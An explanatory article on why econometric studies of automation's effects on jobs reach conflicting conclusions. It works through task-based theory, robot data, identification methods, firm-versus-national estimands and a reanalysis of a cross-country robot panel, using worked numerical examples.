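# Why econometric studies of automation's effects on jobs reach conflicting conclusions

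## How automation can lower or raise employment, and how economists test it

Automation is the use of machines or software to do work that people used to do. Economists have long asked whether it lowers or raises employment, and for about a decade they have tried to answer this with detailed records of industrial robots and, more recently, of artificial intelligence, with conflicting results. Their studies are econometric, meaning that they use statistics to estimate effects from past data, usually without an experiment.

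Acemoglu and Restrepo's *Robots and Jobs* found that employment fell in the parts of the United States where industry adopted more robots. According to MIT Sloan, they estimated that one more robot per thousand workers lowers the share of the population in work by 0.2 percentage points and wages by 0.42%. *Robots and Employment*, by Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito (2022), made a similar comparison between areas of Japan and found that one more robot per thousand workers raised employment by 2.2%, whereas the corresponding American figure was a 1.6% fall. Koch and colleagues studied firms and found that those adopting robots increased employment. Bessen's *Automation and jobs* lists that result alongside two robot studies that found no effect on employment and one that found a loss.

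Newer research on AI also produces conflicting findings. Much of it relies on exposure, a score for how much a technology could affect, or is used in, the tasks of an occupation, industry or region. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used American payroll records and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had grown as fast as employment of people the same age in less exposed occupations. The AI company Anthropic, however, found that unemployment among young workers in exposed occupations was flat. A note from the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2026) reports another two contrasting findings. Johnston and Makridis associate exposure to AI with rising employment in whole sectors, while Tucker finds less hiring of early-career workers in exposed industries just after the release of ChatGPT.

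Some of these conflicts are real, and others arise because the studies measure different things. Telling them apart requires knowing how automation could affect jobs in principle and how economists test for those effects.

### Tasks, displacement and productivity

Much of the recent literature builds on Acemoglu and Restrepo's framework, in which making a product means completing a range of tasks. For a car, these would include welding, painting, fitting the seats and inspecting the result. A firm gives each task to workers or machines, whichever is cheaper, provided that a machine can do it. Automation means that machines become able to do more of the tasks.

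Adachi and colleagues, who use the same framework, order tasks from 0 to 1, starting with those in which robots have the greatest advantage over people. Robots do every task up to a technological frontier, and people do the rest. When the frontier advances, robots take over some of the workers' tasks, and the resulting fall in demand for labour is the displacement effect. But the product also becomes cheaper to make, since otherwise the firm would have kept its workers on those tasks. If the firm passes the saving on, customers buy more, and the extra output requires more labour in the tasks that people still do. This rise in demand for labour is the productivity effect. Part of it can occur in other industries, because people who pay less for a car have more money to spend on other things.

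Acemoglu and Restrepo also allow for new tasks in which people have an advantage over machines, such as programming and repairing robots. These tasks raise the demand for labour, but in the theory they need not appear as fast as old tasks disappear, arise in the same towns, or suit the same people.

The framework does not say which force is larger. With wages given, the equation of Adachi and colleagues for an industry's labour demand comes down to this:

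change in labour demand = −(loss from tasks handed to robots) + (ε − σ) × (fall in unit cost)

Here ε (epsilon) measures how strongly customers respond to a lower price, and σ (sigma) measures how readily producers substitute one task for another when relative costs change. The first term is always negative. The second is positive only if ε exceeds σ. If ε is smaller than σ, cheaper production reduces the demand for labour further, because firms use more of the tasks that have become cheaper. These quantities can differ between industries, countries and decades, so economists have to measure the sign of the total.

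### Labour per unit and the demand for the product

Suppose 100 workers in a mill make 1,000 yards of cloth a day, and a new machine halves the labour needed per yard. If the mill still makes 1,000 yards, it needs 50 workers. At 1,600 yards it needs 80, at 2,000 yards it needs all 100, and at 3,000 yards it needs 150. Employment falls if output less than doubles and rises if output more than doubles.

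How much cloth the mill can sell depends on the price. Bessen (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, considers the case in which wages are the only cost and competition forces firms to pass on the whole saving, so doubling output per worker halves the price. The price elasticity of demand, ε, is the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1%. Since employment equals the quantity demanded divided by output per worker, Bessen concludes that a 1% rise in output per worker changes employment by ε − 1 per cent. Jobs therefore grow if the elasticity is above 1 and shrink if it is below 1.

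The middle column of this table applies the rule to the mill. The last column changes one assumption, the cost of running the machine. That cost is now 80% of the wages the machine saves per yard, so the price of cloth falls by only 10%.

| Elasticity of demand | Workers if the price halves | Workers if the price falls by 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 71 | 53 |
| 1 | 100 | 56 |
| 1.5 | 141 | 59 |
| 2 | 200 | 62 |

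The same machine, replacing the same work, can double the mill's workforce or cut it nearly in half. With the expensive machine, the mill would employ as many people as before only if the elasticity exceeded 6.5.

Bessen's historical cases show that automation can raise employment in an industry during one period and lower it in another. Output per worker in cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold during the nineteenth century, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, and employment grew. The American broadwoven cloth industry still had over 300,000 production workers in 1958, but only 16,000 in 2011. Primary steel went from over 500,000 to 100,000 in the same period. Trade accounts for some of these losses, especially since the mid-1990s, but Bessen attributes most of them to technology and changing demand. In the early nineteenth century the average adult owned one set of clothing,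 so people bought much more cloth when it became cheaper. A century and a half later most people had full closets, and further price cuts increased sales only a little. A sound estimate from one decade may therefore be a poor guide to another, even for the same industry.

Economists disagree about what determines whether automation raises or lowers employment. As Bessen describes their view, Acemoglu and Restrepo expect labour demand to rise when automation brings rapid productivity growth and to fall when that growth is modest. He objects that productivity in textiles and steel grew at similar rates while those industries were hiring and while they were shedding workers, and concludes that the elasticity of product demand is the deciding factor. His objection is strong for those two industries, but his model assumes technology makes each worker more productive and leaves out the cost of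 the machine. The table's last column is closer to the case that worries Acemoglu and Restrepo, in which a machine takes over much of the work but saves little money.

### What counts as an industrial robot

Testing these effects requires a measure of automation. For robots, economists usually use data from the International Federation of Robotics (IFR), the industry's association. Müller (2025) describes the IFR's methods in *World Robotics 2025*. The IFR largely follows the International Organization for Standardization in defining an industrial robot as a manipulator, typically an arm, that moves along at least three axes and runs under automatic control. Users can reprogram its movements without altering the hardware, and can adapt it to a different application with some alteration.

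The IFR's count of industrial robots covers only a narrow part of automation. It excludes automated storage systems and equipment built solely to load a machine tool or place parts on circuit boards. The IFR classifies a wheeled vehicle that carries parts around a factory as a service robot. If an arm is mounted on the vehicle, the arm counts as an industrial robot, but the vehicle still does not. The count also excludes software. A plant can therefore automate a great deal of work without adding any industrial robots to the count.

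Nearly all robot suppliers report their installations by country, industry and application, and national associations fill gaps. Müller is frank about the weak points:

- Some suppliers report shipments instead of installations. A robot may then appear in the wrong year, or in the wrong country if a reseller exports it.
- Outside Japan, nobody observes how many robots are in use. The IFR adds up the installations of the past 12 years and assumes that every robot stops work after that. A pilot study in 2000 pointed to a service life nearer 15 years, while recent low-cost robots may last less than five.
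- To protect suppliers' confidentiality, the IFR moves small entries into an "unspecified" category, so part of an industry's robots can vanish from its own row.
- Up to 2010, the figures for the United States, Canada and Mexico exist only as a North American total.

*Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*, a September 2026 release from the International Federation of Robotics, reports that 5 million industrial robots were working worldwide in 2025. Factories installed more than 600,000 that year, including 354,000 in China and almost 38,500 in the United States. These figures are unit counts, so a small assembly arm counts the same as a large welding robot. Adachi and colleagues' Japanese data are unusual because they also record sales values for each application, back to 1978.

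AI does not come in units that suppliers could ship and report, so researchers fall back on exposure scores or, where available, adoption data, which record a particular firm's or worker's use of the technology.

### The statistical tools

Imagine two towns, one with a car plant and one with a food factory. Between 2000 and 2010, only the car plant installs robots. The share of adults in work falls from 62% to 58% in the car town and from 62% to 60% in the food town.

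Employment also fell by 2 points in the food town, which had no robots, so the car town's full 4-point fall cannot be attributed to robots. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts the change in a less affected group from the change in the affected group. Here, subtracting minus 2 from minus 4 gives an estimated effect of minus 2 points. This estimate is right only if employment in the car town would have changed by the same amount as in the food town had the robots never come. Economists call such a condition an identifying assumption, meaning one that must hold for a comparison to isolate the effect of the technology.

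With several hundred towns instead of two, a researcher would run a regression, which finds the equation that best relates one quantity to others. Here the equation would relate each town's change in employment to its change in robots per thousand workers. The researcher can add other variables, called controls, such as competition from imports or residents' schooling, to compare towns that are alike in those respects. Adding controls does not always improve the estimate. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues control for the education level of occupations, the gap for young workers in exposed occupations shrinks. They point out that something connected with education could explain the gap, or education could be the channel through which AI acts, in which case the control removes part of the effect they want to measure.

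Economists cannot observe how employment in the car town would have changed without robots, but they can check how it was changing before robots arrived. If it was already falling faster than the food town's in the 1990s, the comparison has a pre-trend, a difference between the groups that began before the technology arrived, and the older decline probably explains some of the 2 points. Acemoglu and Restrepo checked for this and found that the American areas most exposed to robots after 1990 had not followed a different trend before 1990. Brynjolfsson and colleagues report that more and less exposed occupations diverged somewhat before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. Finding no pre-trend is reassuring, but it cannot rule out that something else hurt car towns in the same years that robots arrived.

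Firms also choose when to automate. If car sales boom, a plant may buy robots and hire people at the same time, so a simple comparison would make it look as if the robots created the jobs. To avoid this problem, researchers use an instrument, which is a source of variation in automation that they assume affects jobs only through automation. Adachi and colleagues use the price of robots. Welding robots became much cheaper in Japan, while the price of assembly robots fell less, so industries that do a lot of welding had a stronger reason to automate regardless of their own sales. The researchers then use only the part of the increase in robots that the instrument predicts. No test can fully confirm that an instrument affects jobs only through automation. For example, car makers buy so many robots that their own demand might change the price, so Adachi and colleagues repeated the analysis without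 the automobile and electrical machinery industries, and their result held.

Chance also affects the estimate. A different set of towns would have given a somewhat different number than minus 2, and the standard error measures how far such estimates typically scatter. A 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors to either side of the estimate. If researchers could repeat the study many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the true effect. With a standard error of 0.5 points, the interval for the car town runs from about minus 3 to minus 1. Because this excludes zero, economists would call the estimate statistically significant. With a standard error of 1.5, the interval runs from about minus 5 to plus 1. That is compatible with either a severe loss of jobs or a small gain, so reporting it as evidence that robots had no effect would be a mistake.

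Estimates are often close to the threshold for statistical significance. Anthropic found a 14% drop in the rate at which young workers start jobs in exposed occupations, and described it as just barely significant. A confidence interval also accounts only for chance. If car towns were losing jobs for some reason other than robots, data on more car towns would narrow the interval without bringing the estimate closer to the true effect.

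## Firm, industry, region, economy: what each comparison estimates

Two studies can disagree even when neither is distorted by pre-trends or chance, because they may measure different quantities. Economists call the exact quantity that a study's comparison measures its estimand. One estimand is the change in employment at firms that bought robots, relative to similar firms that did not. Another is the change in the number of people at work in the whole country, relative to the same country without robots. "The effect of robots on jobs" is too vague to be an estimand because it could mean either. In the same economy and year, one of these changes can be positive and the other negative.

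### One economy, four answers

Suppose an economy has two regions, A and B, with 50,000 workers in each. One industry has 100 firms, all in region A, with 100 workers each. Twenty of the firms automate, cut their prices and win customers, and each grows to 110 workers, adding 200 jobs in total. Some of those customers come from the other 80 firms, which shed 500 of their 8,000 workers, or 6.25%.

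Restaurants, repair shops and other local services in region A hire 100 people because the layoffs have made it easier to find staff. The industry's goods are also cheaper, so households in both regions spend more on other things, which creates 250 jobs, 125 in each region. Suppose nothing else changes, so automation causes every gain and loss. Four economists then study this economy.

- An economist who studies firms sees adopters grow by 10% while the others shrink by 6.25%. Adopters do better by 16.25 percentage points.
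- An economist who studies the industry counts 9,700 workers where there used to be 10,000, a fall of 3%.
- An economist who studies regions finds that region A lost 300 industrial jobs and gained 100 in local services and 125 from the extra spending. Its employment is down by 75, or 0.15%. Region B gained 125 jobs, or 0.25%, so region A did worse by 0.4 points.
- An economist with figures for the whole economy finds 50 more jobs than before, a rise of 0.05%.

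All four counts are correct. In practice the industry figure would differ a little, because researchers usually compare an industry with other industries as well as with its own past. The rest of this economy gained 350 jobs on a base of 90,000, or about 0.4%, so the industry would appear to do 3.4 percentage points worse than the rest.

### Business stealing

Only 10 of the 16.25 points in the firm study are growth at the adopters, and the other 6.25 are losses at their competitors. Business stealing is the growth of adopting firms at the expense of competitors that did not adopt. It distorts a comparison between firms because the competitors are the benchmark, so adopters look better as their competitors lose more customers.

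Business stealing is one kind of spillover, an effect of automation on firms, regions or workers that did not automate. A difference-in-differences estimate gives the effect on adopters only if spillovers onto the comparison group are negligible. *Regional Data in Macroeconomics* (Chodorow-Reich, 2019) illustrates this assumption with a drug trial, which goes wrong if giving the drug to Jane changes the blood pressure of Joe, who is in the control group. Firms that sell to the same customers normally do affect each other in this way.

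Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025), in *Robots and Workers*, found gains at firms that adopted robots and losses at their competitors in Dutch records for 2009 to 2020. Hours worked at adopting firms rose by 4.3% relative to comparable firms that did not adopt. Among firms without robots, hours worked were 6% lower when the share of their industry's sales going to competitors with robots was one standard deviation (a measure of the usual spread between firms) higher. Firms that adopted robots at some point employed less than 7% of the workers in the sample, so moderate losses spread over many competitors could easily outweigh the adopters' gains.

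*Robots and Work*, a study of American manufacturing plants from 2010 to 2022, reports a similar pattern. Employment rose by about 15% at plants that adopted robots, relative to matched plants that did not. Non-adopters lost employment, and the effect on whole industries was negligible. The gain at adopting plants therefore doesn't show that robots raised employment across an industry.

The competitors that lose jobs may also be abroad. If 400 of the 500 lost jobs in the invented industry had been at foreign factories, the home industry would have gained 100 jobs. In their literature survey, *The Effects of Automation on Labor Demand*, Aghion, Antonin and colleagues (2022) note that French firms lose employment when their competitors automate, but argue that enough of the loss falls on other countries to matter for policy. On their account, a country that taxed robots on its own could end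 up with fewer industrial jobs. Countries cannot all gain jobs by taking customers from one another, so a national estimate of this kind does not apply to all countries at once.

For the same reason, the results of a few early adopters are a poor guide to an industry in which every firm automates. Minton and Mulligan (2024), in *A Market Interpretation of Treatment Effects*, distinguish the gap between treated firms and others, the effect on the treated firms themselves, and the effect of treating the entire market. In the invented industry, the gap is 16.25 points and the effect on the adopters is 10%. Estimating the effect of automating all 100 firms requires an assumption about how business stealing grows. Suppose it is proportional to the number of adopters. Twenty adopters reduce employment at every firm by 6.25%, including the adopters, which would otherwise have grown by 16.25%. If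 all 100 firms automated, each would still gain 16.25% from its own automation but lose 31.25% to its rivals, so employment in the industry would fall by 15%.

Studying a smaller group of adopters does not bring the estimate closer to the industry effect. If a single firm automates, each of its 99 rivals loses about a third of a worker, too little to notice, so the gap of 16.25 points is almost exactly the effect on the adopter. Yet the rivals lose about 31 jobs in total while the adopter gains 16, and automating the whole industry would still cut its employment by 15%. Minton and Mulligan reach the same conclusion for revenue. When some producers become more productive, the price falls for everyone. Those producers' revenue rises relative to the rest, but if the elasticity of demand is below 1, total revenue would shrink once all producers had the improvement.

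### The missing intercept

Regional comparisons include some effects that firm and industry studies leave out, such as the 100 workers whom local services hired. They leave out whatever automation does to all regions alike. *From Cross-section to Aggregates*, a set of lecture slides from the economist Benjamin Moll's website, sets out the problem for government spending. With automation in its place, the equation is:

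y = α + βx + γX + u

Here y is the percentage change in a region's employment, x is automation in that region, and X is average automation across all regions. The effect of a region's own automation is β, and γ is the effect on every region of automation anywhere in the economy. Growth that would have happened anyway is α, and u stands for other local events. Subtracting region B's equation from region A's gives:

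y(A) − y(B) = β × [x(A) − x(B)] + [u(A) − u(B)]

Both α and γX cancel because they are the same in the two regions. In the invented economy, x is 1 in region A and 0 in region B, so X is 0.5. The regional comparison gives β = −0.4. Cheaper goods raised employment by 0.25% in both regions, so γX is 0.25, and no comparison between the regions could detect it. The national effect is the average of βx over the two regions plus γX, or −0.2 + 0.25 = 0.05%.

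A regression puts the common term in the intercept, the constant that applies to every region, along with everything else that happened nationwide. Comparing groups therefore cannot reveal an effect common to all of them, which economists call the missing intercept. A researcher who ignored it would multiply −0.4 by the average automation of 0.5, get −0.2%, and conclude that the economy lost 200 jobs, when it gained 50. For firms, the same shortcut gives the opposite error. The fifth of the industry that automated did 16.25 points better than the rest, which would suggest 325 extra jobs, but the industry lost 300.

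The common term includes monetary policy responses as well as cheaper goods. If automation lowers inflation and the central bank responds by cutting interest rates, the cut affects every region. Chodorow-Reich treats such national reactions as a separate reason that regional and national effects differ, since a central bank would not react to events in one small area.

He also shows that a regional effect can be real and large while the national effect is zero. In his example, a subsidy lets employers in one region hire more people, but the country has a fixed number of workers, who move freely between regions. If there are 50 equal regions and the subsidy raises employment in one by 2% relative to the others, employment there grows by 1.96% and falls by 0.04% in each of the other 49, so the national total does not change. For areas the size of American states or smaller, Chodorow-Reich finds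 that spillovers onto the comparison group usually distort the local estimate very little, provided that the event under study affects demand and does not make people or capital move. Even then, the local estimate does not reveal the national effect, because tiny effects on many areas can add up to a large one.

### From a relative effect to a national total

Researchers need a model to estimate a national total from a difference between regions. The model has to specify what the comparison doesn't measure: how much more people buy when prices fall, where the goods they buy come from, and whether people who lose their jobs move, change industry or stop working. Small changes to the invented economy show how much the estimated total depends on these assumptions.

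| Version of the invented economy | Region A | Region B | A minus B | Whole economy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As described above | −75 jobs (−0.15%) | +125 jobs (+0.25%) | −0.4 points | +50 jobs |
| Cheaper goods create 150 jobs instead of 250 | −125 jobs (−0.25%) | +75 jobs (+0.15%) | −0.4 points | −50 jobs |
| The 100 people hired by services find that work in region B | −175 jobs (−0.35%) | +225 jobs (+0.45%) | −0.8 points | +50 jobs |

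With weaker demand, the economy loses jobs, but the regional comparison produces the same estimate as before. When the laid-off workers move, the regional gap doubles even though the national total does not change. Data on more regions would only make the estimates in the column of differences more precise.

Some robot studies use a model to get from firm or regional estimates to effects on the whole economy. Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2018), in *Adjusting to Robots*, state that going from their German regional estimates to aggregate effects "needs a model", and use one from Acemoglu and Restrepo. Humlum (2019), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, finds that Danish firms expanded output, laid off production workers and hired tech workers when they adopted robots. He then builds these firms into a model of the whole economy in which workers can change occupation. Such a model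 must account for the people who leave a firm as well as the firm's own growth.

Critics object that national estimates depend too heavily on assumptions. The Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, praised Acemoglu and Restrepo's local estimates for the United States but called the assumptions behind their national ones "stylized and largely unrealistic". Research on imports from China uses the same kind of regional comparison, and its models make different assumptions about how easily people move between regions and how long they stay out of work. *Places versus people* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2025) argues that these assumptions affect who appears to gain and lose. Its data favour models in which fewer people move and more stay out of work for a long time.

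Albrecht (2025), in *The Invisible Hand Screws Up Your Regression*, compares two models of how Chinese imports affected American employment. In Adão, Arkolakis and Esposito's model, a shrinking industrial centre also makes nearby firms less productive, and the country loses 2.2 million jobs. In Lyon and Waugh's model, the number of people who want to work responds to the shock, and the country gains about 1.5 million. Regional comparisons cannot settle which is right, because the models differ over effects common to all regions, which cancel out when regions are compared. Albrecht therefore declines to say whether simply scaling regional estimates up to the whole country overstates or understates the damage.

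The models are still useful because they make hidden assumptions explicit, and other researchers can test some of those, as Autor and colleagues did with migration. But a national job total derived from regional data deserves much less confidence than the regional estimate it is based on.

Chodorow-Reich argues that the regional estimate can serve as a limit on the national effect if theory establishes the direction of the spillovers. An economist who was sure that automation in region A had not reduced employment in region B could say that the invented economy lost at most 200 jobs. The economist would have to be confident that the common effect is not negative, but would not have to estimate how much people spend on cheaper goods. That confidence is hard to justify for robots, because firms in region B may compete with the adopters in region A.

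### Jobs and the people who held them

All the figures so far count jobs, so they don't show what happened to the people who held them. A firm that automates and grows from 100 workers to 110 may have kept everyone and hired 10 more, or it may have dismissed 30 welders and hired 40 technicians and salespeople. A firm-level study of total employment cannot distinguish the two cases.

Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen used records of individual Dutch workers to separate those whose tasks robots can take over, such as blue-collar workers in routine jobs, from everyone else. After a firm adopted robots, wages of the directly affected workers were about 5.4% lower and those of the others about 3.4% higher. These figures partly reflected who worked at these firms. When the researchers followed the same people over time, the loss shrank to 1% and the gain to 1.5%. Robot-adopting firms already employed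 people with higher earning potential in the tasks that robots did not take over, which had made the gain look larger. Even within one firm, average pay in a group of jobs is a different estimand from the pay of particular people.

Dauth, Findeisen and colleagues (2021), in *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots*, found that German areas more exposed to robots had fewer manufacturing jobs, but new service jobs made up for them. People already working in manufacturing became more likely to stay at their plant, often in a new role. Most of the adjustment came from young people entering the labour market, who started in services instead. A study that followed only existing workers would have found little harm on average and missed the manufacturing jobs that young people didn't get. Results also differed among existing workers, since those who stayed at their plants earned more while those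 who had to leave earned considerably less.

By contrast, Autor and colleagues show that American areas facing heavy competition from Chinese imports regained all the jobs they had lost and more after 2010, but the workers exposed to that competition did not, on average, recover. People who had worked in manufacturing were more likely to leave employment or take lower-paid work, and less likely to move to another area. The new jobs, many of them in relatively low-paid services, went largely to other people, including many starting their first job. The study concerns trade, so its estimates do not apply to robots, but it shows that an area can regain its jobs without its former factory workers recovering.

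Whether an exposed area appears to recover also depends on how a study measures employment. Exposed places gained jobs relative to their initial population while the share of residents in work fell further than elsewhere, because fewer people moved away. Suppose a town grows from 1,000 adults and 600 jobs to 1,060 adults and 620 jobs. The share of adults in work falls from 60% to 58.5% even though there are more jobs, so a study that counts jobs and one that uses the share in work could report opposite effects on employment.

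### Short-run and long-run effects

What a study estimates also depends on when researchers stop counting. In the invented economy, layoffs at the 80 competitors might come within months, while households take a few years to notice lower prices and spend the savings. An economist who counted jobs after the layoffs and the hiring by local services, but before the extra spending, would find a net loss of 200 rather than the eventual gain of 50.

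Real recoveries can take much longer. The NBER's *Labor Market Adaptation to Rising Import Competition*, a digest of work by Autor and colleagues, reports that total employment in exposed areas fell at first, recovered after about 2009 and was 2 points higher by 2019. Much of the earlier research on Chinese imports used data ending around 2007, so its estimates, though not wrong for the years they covered, captured only the losses.

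There are theoretical reasons to expect something similar with automation, since new tasks for people take time to appear. Aghion and colleagues describe a model by Acemoglu and Restrepo in which firms develop these tasks because automation has lowered wages. A later rise in jobs therefore need not mean that workers are better off. Studies of adoption often end before such effects could appear. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen had 12 years of Dutch data, but their year-by-year analysis of wages ends one year after a firm adopted robots.

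### What each design leaves out

The table lists the main designs and the quantity each one estimates. The entries are for studies that have dealt with pre-trends and other causes, so the last column shows what each design misses even in a perfect study.

| Design | Estimand | Effects left out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm adoption | Change in employment at adopting firms, relative to similar firms that did not adopt | Jobs created in other industries. Losses at competitors enter with the wrong sign and look like gains from adoption. |
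| Industry panel | Change in employment in industries that automated more, relative to industries that automated less | Effects common to all industries. Jobs that cheaper goods create elsewhere make the automating industry look worse. |
| Regional exposure | Change in employment in more exposed areas, relative to less exposed areas | Effects common to all areas, such as lower prices and national policy. Migration and trade can widen or narrow the gap. |
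| Occupational exposure | Change in employment or pay in more exposed occupations, relative to less exposed ones | Effects common to all occupations, and the later careers of people who change occupation |
| Following individual workers | Change in earnings or employment of people in affected jobs, relative to similar people in other jobs | People whom firms never hired, and new jobs that go to others |
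| Model of the whole economy | National change in employment, given the model's assumptions | Any channel that the model omits |

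## Cross-country industry panels

*Robots at work* (Graetz and Michaels, 2018) was the first study to estimate what industrial robots contribute to the economy. It used a panel, which is data that follow the same units over time, in this case industries in 17 countries from 1993 to 2007. The study compared these industries to test whether productivity, wages and hours worked changed differently where robot density, the number of robots per million hours of work, rose faster.

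### The regression

Bekhtiar, Bittschi and Sellner (2021), in *Robots at Work?*, reran the analysis with the original code. Slightly rewritten, the regression is:

ΔY(c,i) = β × R(c,i) + country(c) + γ × controls(c,i) + u(c,i)

Each observation is one industry i in one country c, such as food production in Germany. ΔY is the change in the logarithm of an outcome, such as hours worked, between 1993 and 2007. R is the rank of the industry's increase in robot density among all observations, from 0 for the smallest to 1 for the largest. The controls include the industry's initial wages and its investment in computers and other capital, and u stands for everything else.

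Because the regression uses changes, permanent differences between industries drop out. The country term removes whatever affected all of a country's industries alike, such as a recession, but not worldwide trends in particular industries. Removing those requires industry effects, a separate term for each industry that absorbs its average change across countries.

Industry effects can reverse a result, as this invented example shows:

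| | New robots per million hours | Change in hours worked |
|---|---|---|
| Country P, car making | 9 | −5% |
| Country P, education | 0 | +10% |
| Country Q, car making | 3 | −15% |
| Country Q, education | 0 | +5% |

With country effects alone, each additional robot is associated with about 2.2% fewer hours, because in both countries car makers bought robots and shrank relative to education. With industry effects added, the estimate depends on how that gap differs between the countries. The change in hours was 15 points worse in car making than in education in country P, and 20 points worse in country Q, which bought fewer robots. Country P's six additional robots are therefore associated with 5 points more hours, a gain of about 0.8% per robot.

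### Two instruments and their assumptions

A growing industry may buy robots because it is growing, so Graetz and Michaels used two instruments. Both describe American industries in 1980, before robots were common:

- Replaceable hours is the share of an industry's hours worked in occupations whose titles match something robots do, according to the IFR.
- Reaching and handling is the share of an industry's tasks that require those movements, which are typical of robots.

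Each instrument has one value per industry, the same in every country. Industry effects would absorb it completely, so researchers cannot use the two together. The rerun has 224 observations but only 14 industries, so each instrument takes at most 14 values, and adding countries would not raise that number.

Using replaceable hours requires assuming that industries with many such hours in 1980 had no other reason to develop differently after 1993. This is doubtful because, as Bekhtiar and colleagues point out, manufacturing and mining face worldwide price competition, while education serves mainly the home market and governments regulate or subsidise utilities and farming. Robots are only one possible reason that hours fell by about 16% on average in manufacturing and mining over the period but rose by about 2% in the other industries.

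The reaching and handling instrument has a more obvious problem. An instrument should push robot use in the same direction in every industry it affects, a condition called monotonicity. Across all industries, those with more reaching and handling acquired more robots, but within manufacturing they acquired fewer.

An instrumental estimate divides the instrument's association with the outcome by its association with robot use. One such instrument is the amount of reaching and handling in an industry's work. Within manufacturing, industries with more of it had faster productivity growth (a coefficient of 4.42) but slower growth in robot use (−4.47). Dividing the first coefficient by the second gives −0.99, which would mean that robots make industries less productive. Bekhtiar and colleagues advise against relying on this instrument. Their advice seems right because, across the whole economy,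 the instrument predicts robot use mainly by distinguishing manufacturing from other industries.

### What the original study found

Graetz and Michaels estimated that robots added about 0.37 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or roughly 5% over 14 years. Total factor productivity, which measures output relative to labour and capital together, also rose, and prices fell. They found no significant reduction in total employment, but low-skilled workers' share of it declined. In a 2015 draft, they had also reported higher wages and some evidence that middle-skilled workers lost hours too.

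The finding on total employment is uncertain. With the replaceable-hours instrument and nearly the original controls, Bekhtiar and colleagues estimate that a rise of ten percentiles in the robot ranking lowers hours by about 5%. The 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 10% to a rise of 1.5%, so the estimate is not statistically significant, but a large fall remains possible. They then control for the age of the workforce, because an ageing workforce may encourage firms to automate and also affect productivity or employment directly. With these controls, and without four countries that lack the age data, the estimated fall grows to nearly 7% and becomes statistically significant.

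### A few industries have most of the robots

Between 1993 and 2007, robot density in transport equipment rose from 5.4 to 13.4 robots per million hours. The next-largest rise was in chemicals, from 1.2 to 4.5. Density rose from 0.02 to 0.08 in education and from 0.01 to 0.03 in construction. The average increase was 1.8 in manufacturing and mining and about 0.03 in other industries.

Ranking the observations hides how unevenly robot use grew. In an earlier version of the critique, Bekhtiar and colleagues calculated that an industry at the median gained 0.087 more robots per million hours than one at the 5th percentile, while an industry at the 95th percentile gained 7.823 more than one at the median. The regression treats these two differences as equal because each spans 45 percentiles, even though the second is about 90 times as large.

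Industries without robots are probably a poor benchmark for factories, because hours, wages and prices in the two would probably have changed differently even if factories had not adopted robots. Bekhtiar and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis for manufacturing and mining alone. The table shows their estimates, converted to the effect of a ten-percentile rise in the robot ranking. All three columns control for trade and the make-up of the workforce, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

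| Outcome | All industries, replaceable hours | Manufacturing and mining, replaceable hours | All industries, industry effects instead of an instrument |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour productivity | +12.8%* | +6.3%* | +3.4% |
| Prices | −8.4%* | −4.8% | −2.2% |
| Hours worked | −6.6%* | +6.4% | −0.3% |
| Average wage | +0.5% | −0.5%* | −0.2% |
| Low-skilled share of hours | −1.4 points* | −0.1 points | −0.5 points |

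Bekhtiar and colleagues still find a productivity gain, but at about half its original size. For the whole economy, they put it at around 3.5% over the period, or 0.25 percentage points a year. This result is also sensitive to specification. In the first version of their critique, which used only manufacturing, they found no significant productivity effect until they controlled for the age of the workforce. In the version published in 2024, they still concluded that the effect on labour productivity halves.

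The estimates for jobs change much more. Across all industries, the estimate for hours is negative largely because factories shrank while sectors such as education grew. Within manufacturing and mining, industries with more robots shrank less than the others. This difference almost disappears when Bekhtiar and colleagues also control for changes in output and prices. A productivity effect would produce this result, but so would growing industries buying robots because they were growing. With industry effects in place of the instrument, the estimate for hours is close to zero in both samples.

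When the sample is limited to manufacturing and mining, the low-skilled share of hours hardly changes with robot use. The original finding that robots reduced this share therefore depends heavily on comparing these industries with other sectors. Wages fall slightly in the smaller sample, mostly for middle-skilled workers.

### How the robot counts affect the estimates

Bekhtiar and colleagues also replaced the ranking with the raw increase in robots per million hours, and with a logarithmic version of that increase. Restricting the sample cut the productivity estimate substantially with each measure, so the ranking does not explain the drop, though it does make the estimates more precise. The first-stage F-statistic measures how well an instrument predicts robot use, and economists usually want it above 10. When replaceable hours is the instrument and the sample includes all industries, the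 statistic is 34 with the ranking and 5 with the raw increase.

Neither measure is clearly right. Ranking industries by their increase in robot density exaggerates tiny differences between industries with hardly any robots. Results based on the raw increase depend heavily on transport equipment, where robot density rose more than twice as much as in any other industry.

Errors in the IFR's figures matter a great deal in this design because it relies on the figures for individual industries. If some of an industry's robots are recorded as "unspecified", that industry appears to automate less than the same industry in other countries. In a panel ending in 2007, the US figures also have to be derived from the North American total.

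Robot density is also a flawed measure when the outcome is hours worked, because hours are its denominator. Suppose an industry has 1,000 robots and 500 million hours of work, or 2 robots per million hours. If hours fall to 400 million for an unrelated reason, density rises to 2.5 even though the number of robots hasn't changed. A regression could then associate the lost hours with automation. Controlling for industry effects does not solve this problem, though a valid instrument would.

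Even an accurate count of an industry's robots is a poor guide to a typical workplace in it. Bekhtiar and colleagues cite German research that found about 8% of manufacturing plants use robots. Even in motor vehicles and plastics, the industries that use them most, three-quarters of plants have none. An industry's average outcome therefore reflects a few adopters and many competitors that did not automate.

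### Why later panels disagree

Studies using newer panels have found both positive and negative effects on employment. Klenert, Fernandez-Macias and Antón (2020), in *Do robots really destroy jobs?*, combined robot counts with employment by industry in Europe and found that more robots went with more jobs. On VoxEU, they report that one more robot per 1,000 workers was associated with 1.3% higher total employment between 1995 and 2015. According to a European Commission summary, the link is strongest in manufacturing but remains when other sectors are included. Robots do not appear to have contributed to the decline in the low-skilled share of employment.

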